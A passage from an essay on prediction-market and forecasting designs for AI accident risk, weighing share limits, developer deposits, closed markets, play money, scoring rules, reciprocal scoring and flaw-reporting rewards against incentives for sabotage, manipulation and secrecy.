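| Each trader can stake up to $100 | $6,900 | $248 |
| Each trader can hold up to 1,000 YES shares | $990 | $39 |
| 60% chance that the attacker forfeits his winnings | $11,800 | $413 |
| 1,000-share limit and forfeiture | $390 | $39 |
| Pays a tenth of a cent per incident nationwide (46,000 shares) | $46 | Almost nothing |

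Forfeiture is the only change that reduces the attacker's gain without affecting the researcher, but on its own it doesn't bring his gain below the $2,000 that the attack costs him. The share limit does, though it also makes her research nearly worthless. Identity checks don't appear because they change neither figure. They make the share limit harder to get around, and they make investigators more likely to find the attacker in time to withhold his money.

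So these tools can make the hospital contract fairly safe or fairly informative, but not both. Deeper markets don't help, because a larger *b* raises the attacker's and the researcher's gains in the same proportion unless a limit caps them.

### Developers who stake money on their own safety

Under a developer's stake, the company that controls the risk deposits money with an independent holder and loses it if its product causes an accident. The earlier designs try to keep strangers from profiting from accidents, while this one gives the company a reason to avoid them, much as Hanson's bonus gives an employee a reason to want the project to succeed. In effect, the company owns a large number of NO shares that it can't sell.

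Like the hedged developer in the earlier example, a company that would lose only $20 million from an accident has no financial reason to spend $1 million on tests that cut the chance from 5% to 2%. If it also stood to lose a $30 million deposit, the tests would save it $1.5 million on average. Any deposit above about $13.3 million would make the tests worth their cost.

The incentive to cause an accident depends on who receives the lost deposit. If the money goes to people holding YES shares, they could collect $30 million from an accident, a far greater temptation than the one in the hospital market. If it goes to the victims, no stranger has a reason to cause one. A rival might still sabotage the product to hurt the company, but it could do that without the deposit.

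The company would also have a stronger motive to hide an accident or blame it on a human operator, so somebody independent would have to decide the cause. The company could offset its stake by quietly buying YES contracts on a foreign exchange. The deposit contract would have to forbid this, and auditors would have to check for it.

The size of a voluntary deposit might indicate how likely a company thinks an accident is. A company that puts its accident risk at 1% a year expects to lose $300,000 a year on a $30 million deposit, while one that puts it at 10% expects to lose $3 million. If a company refused to deposit anything, that would be a reason to question it about its risk, though a small company might not have the cash. A deposit adds little deterrence against catastrophes, since a disaster that does $100 billion of damage would probably bankrupt the developer anyway.

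### Closed markets and play money

The government or a group of companies could run a market for a few hundred cleared experts, as Looney suggested for terrorism. The experts could trade on secrets without revealing them to the public, and the organizers would know who each trader was. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets inside Google, Ford and Koch Industries. These markets had little trading and weak incentives, and some traders might have had ulterior motives, but the markets' forecasts still had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the firms' own experts.

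Those firms asked about matters they could check within months. A closed market on AI catastrophes would have no such record of checked forecasts, and its members would include some of the people best able to cause an accident. Their managers might also punish them for pessimism, unless they can trade anonymously. Cash winnings could tempt them to neglect their other work or withhold what they know from their own team. To prevent that, Hanson suggests that organizations run their markets in an internal currency and give people credit only for a consistent record of gains. A single lucky or suspicious bet would then be worth much less than it would be in cash.

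Outsiders might also try to corrupt a small panel whose forecasts affect policy. Wüthrich, York and Parkes analyzed a rational briber who wants to push a decision one way, such as a construction company that bribes a climate scientist. They designed a payment rule that concentrates rewards where a change in the forecast would change the decision most. The rule prevents the manipulation entirely if the budget is large enough compared with what the decision is worth to the briber. That would take a very large budget if the briber were an AI company that could lose billions from a safety rule.

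Play money protects hospitals more cheaply. If *b* is Ṁ10,000 on Manifold, the attacker can win about Ṁ46,000. That was worth around $460 at the exchange rate in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and it is worth nothing if he can't exchange it. Few people would attack a hospital for that. But a couple of dollars' worth of mana could also shift a typical Manifold price for two months, so play money makes it easier to mislead readers. Traders have little reason to correct the price or do expensive research.

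### Forecasting contests

A contest pays people for accurate forecasts without requiring them to bet, but the details of the scoring matter. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that under some reward rules, forecasters can do well by convincing others of something false.

A single large prize is also dangerous. Suppose 100 forecasters compete for $10,000, and all of them put the risk of an attack at 5%. If they all report 5%, each will win about $100 on average. A forecaster who reports 60% instead will beat the others if the attack happens, which raises her average winnings to about $500 but also gives her a financial reason to want the attack, since she would then win the full $10,000. Organizers can avoid this by paying everyone a modest amount based on their score.

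Another problem arises when people act on the forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that standard scoring rules can reward experts for changing the world with their predictions. For example, suppose the risk of an attack is 10%, and the hospitals will fix their systems if a forecaster says 20% or more, which cuts the risk to 1%. An honest forecast of 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A forecast of 20% gets 0.046 because it makes the attack so unlikely. The exaggeration helps the hospitals this time, but they can no longer assume her forecasts are honest. Chan also constructs a simple class of scoring rules that avoids the problem.

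The same problem can affect choices between policies. A regulator might use markets to predict what would happen if a fleet of driverless buses stayed on the road and what would happen if it were withdrawn. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some markets of this type, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

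*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses this by having two forecasters compete for a fixed pot, so that each earns the difference between her score and her rival's. If one steers the regulator toward an option whose results are easy to predict, her rival's score improves as much as hers. The regulator can also get honest forecasts for options it doesn't choose by sometimes picking at random, and it can leave catastrophic options out of the draw. But competition doesn't stop a forecaster from secretly arranging an attack, because her rival wouldn't foresee it.

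### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, pays forecasters an amount that doesn't depend on whether the event happens. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without communicating, and each person earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. Because the groups can't coordinate, their best strategy is to give the answer that careful people would reach from the evidence. In a test on questions whose outcomes became known, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid for being right.

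The question never has to settle, so the organizers could ask about human extinction, or about the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and pay everyone the next week. Nobody can earn anything by causing the event, and the design avoids the distortions that come from locking up money for years.

Reciprocal scoring is good at collecting informed opinion, but it has a serious weakness in that it can discourage forecasters from revealing what only they know. Suppose a forecaster has learned of a hidden flaw and puts the risk at 30%, but expects the other group to say 5%. She earns the most by answering 5%, whereas a market would pay her to reveal what she knows.

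Both groups could also make the same mistake. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that a related design, the self-resolving prediction market, makes honesty the best strategy only if the participants have a common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same belief given the same evidence. It is well known that AI experts don't have a common prior. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but expects the other group to think it far-fetched, will move her answer toward theirs.

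### Rewards for reporting a danger

A company or a regulator could pay people who find and report a dangerous flaw, as software firms already do with bug bounties. The reward comes when someone confirms the flaw, so the finder profits from the harm not happening.

The safety researcher who bought YES shares could expect to make $7,841 by saying nothing about the flaw she had found, and to lose $412 if she told her employer and it fixed the problem. She would therefore need a reward of more than $8,253 to be better off reporting it. If she had never bought the shares, she would earn nothing by staying silent, so even a small reward would be enough. An exchange that lists contracts on AI flaws therefore increases the reward needed to make honest reporting the better choice.

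Rewards can also encourage sabotage, since an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. Companies can exclude the people who wrote the code and their associates, though they won't catch every case. A planted flaw that someone reports does less harm than an attack on a hospital. Rewards work only for dangers that somebody can demonstrate, so an insurer who has only noticed a rise in claims couldn't collect one. Rewards also wouldn't give the public a probability of harm.

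### Which design answers which worry

In this table, "secrets" covers both insider trading and leaks, and "carelessness" means moral hazard in the strict sense.

| Design | Causing the event | Misleading prices | Secrets | Carelessness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the good outcome | Removes the reward | No effect | No effect | Reduces it | Expense grows with the number of forecasters |
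| Limit on shares | Reduces the reward | Mixed, since it also limits those who correct the price | Reduces profits | Limits over-hedging | Little reason to do research |
| Payment in proportion to a yearly total | Nearly removes the reward for one attack | No effect | Reduces leaks | Reduces it | No warning about a particular target |
| Barring insiders | Helps only if insiders are the danger | Little effect | Reduces both | Helps if it bars the developer | Loses inside knowledge |
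| Verified identity | Deters people whom police can reach | Some deterrence | Deters insiders | No effect | May scare off whistleblowers |
| Delay and forfeiture | Reduces the reward | No effect | Helps if insiders forfeit too | No effect | Honest sellers may also wait |
| Hidden prices | No effect | Protects the public, not officials | Reduces leaks | No effect | No public warning |
| Developer's stake | Gives the developer a reason to prevent it | No effect | May encourage concealment | Reduces it | Needs an independent judge of the cause |
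| Closed market | Reduces the number of people with a reward | Members may still distort prices | Contains leaks | No effect | Loses outsiders' knowledge |
| Play money | Nearly removes the reward | Makes it cheaper | Reduces profits | Removes hedging | Little reason to do research |
| Contest with modest payments | Nearly removes the reward | Forecasters may still exaggerate | Little effect | Removes hedging | Weak incentives on rare events |
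| Reciprocal scoring | Removes the reward | Shared errors go unnoticed | Discourages revealing them | Removes hedging | Loses private knowledge |
| Reward for reports | Removes the reward for harm, but people may plant flaws | Not applicable | Turns some secrets into warnings | Helps firms find flaws | No probability |
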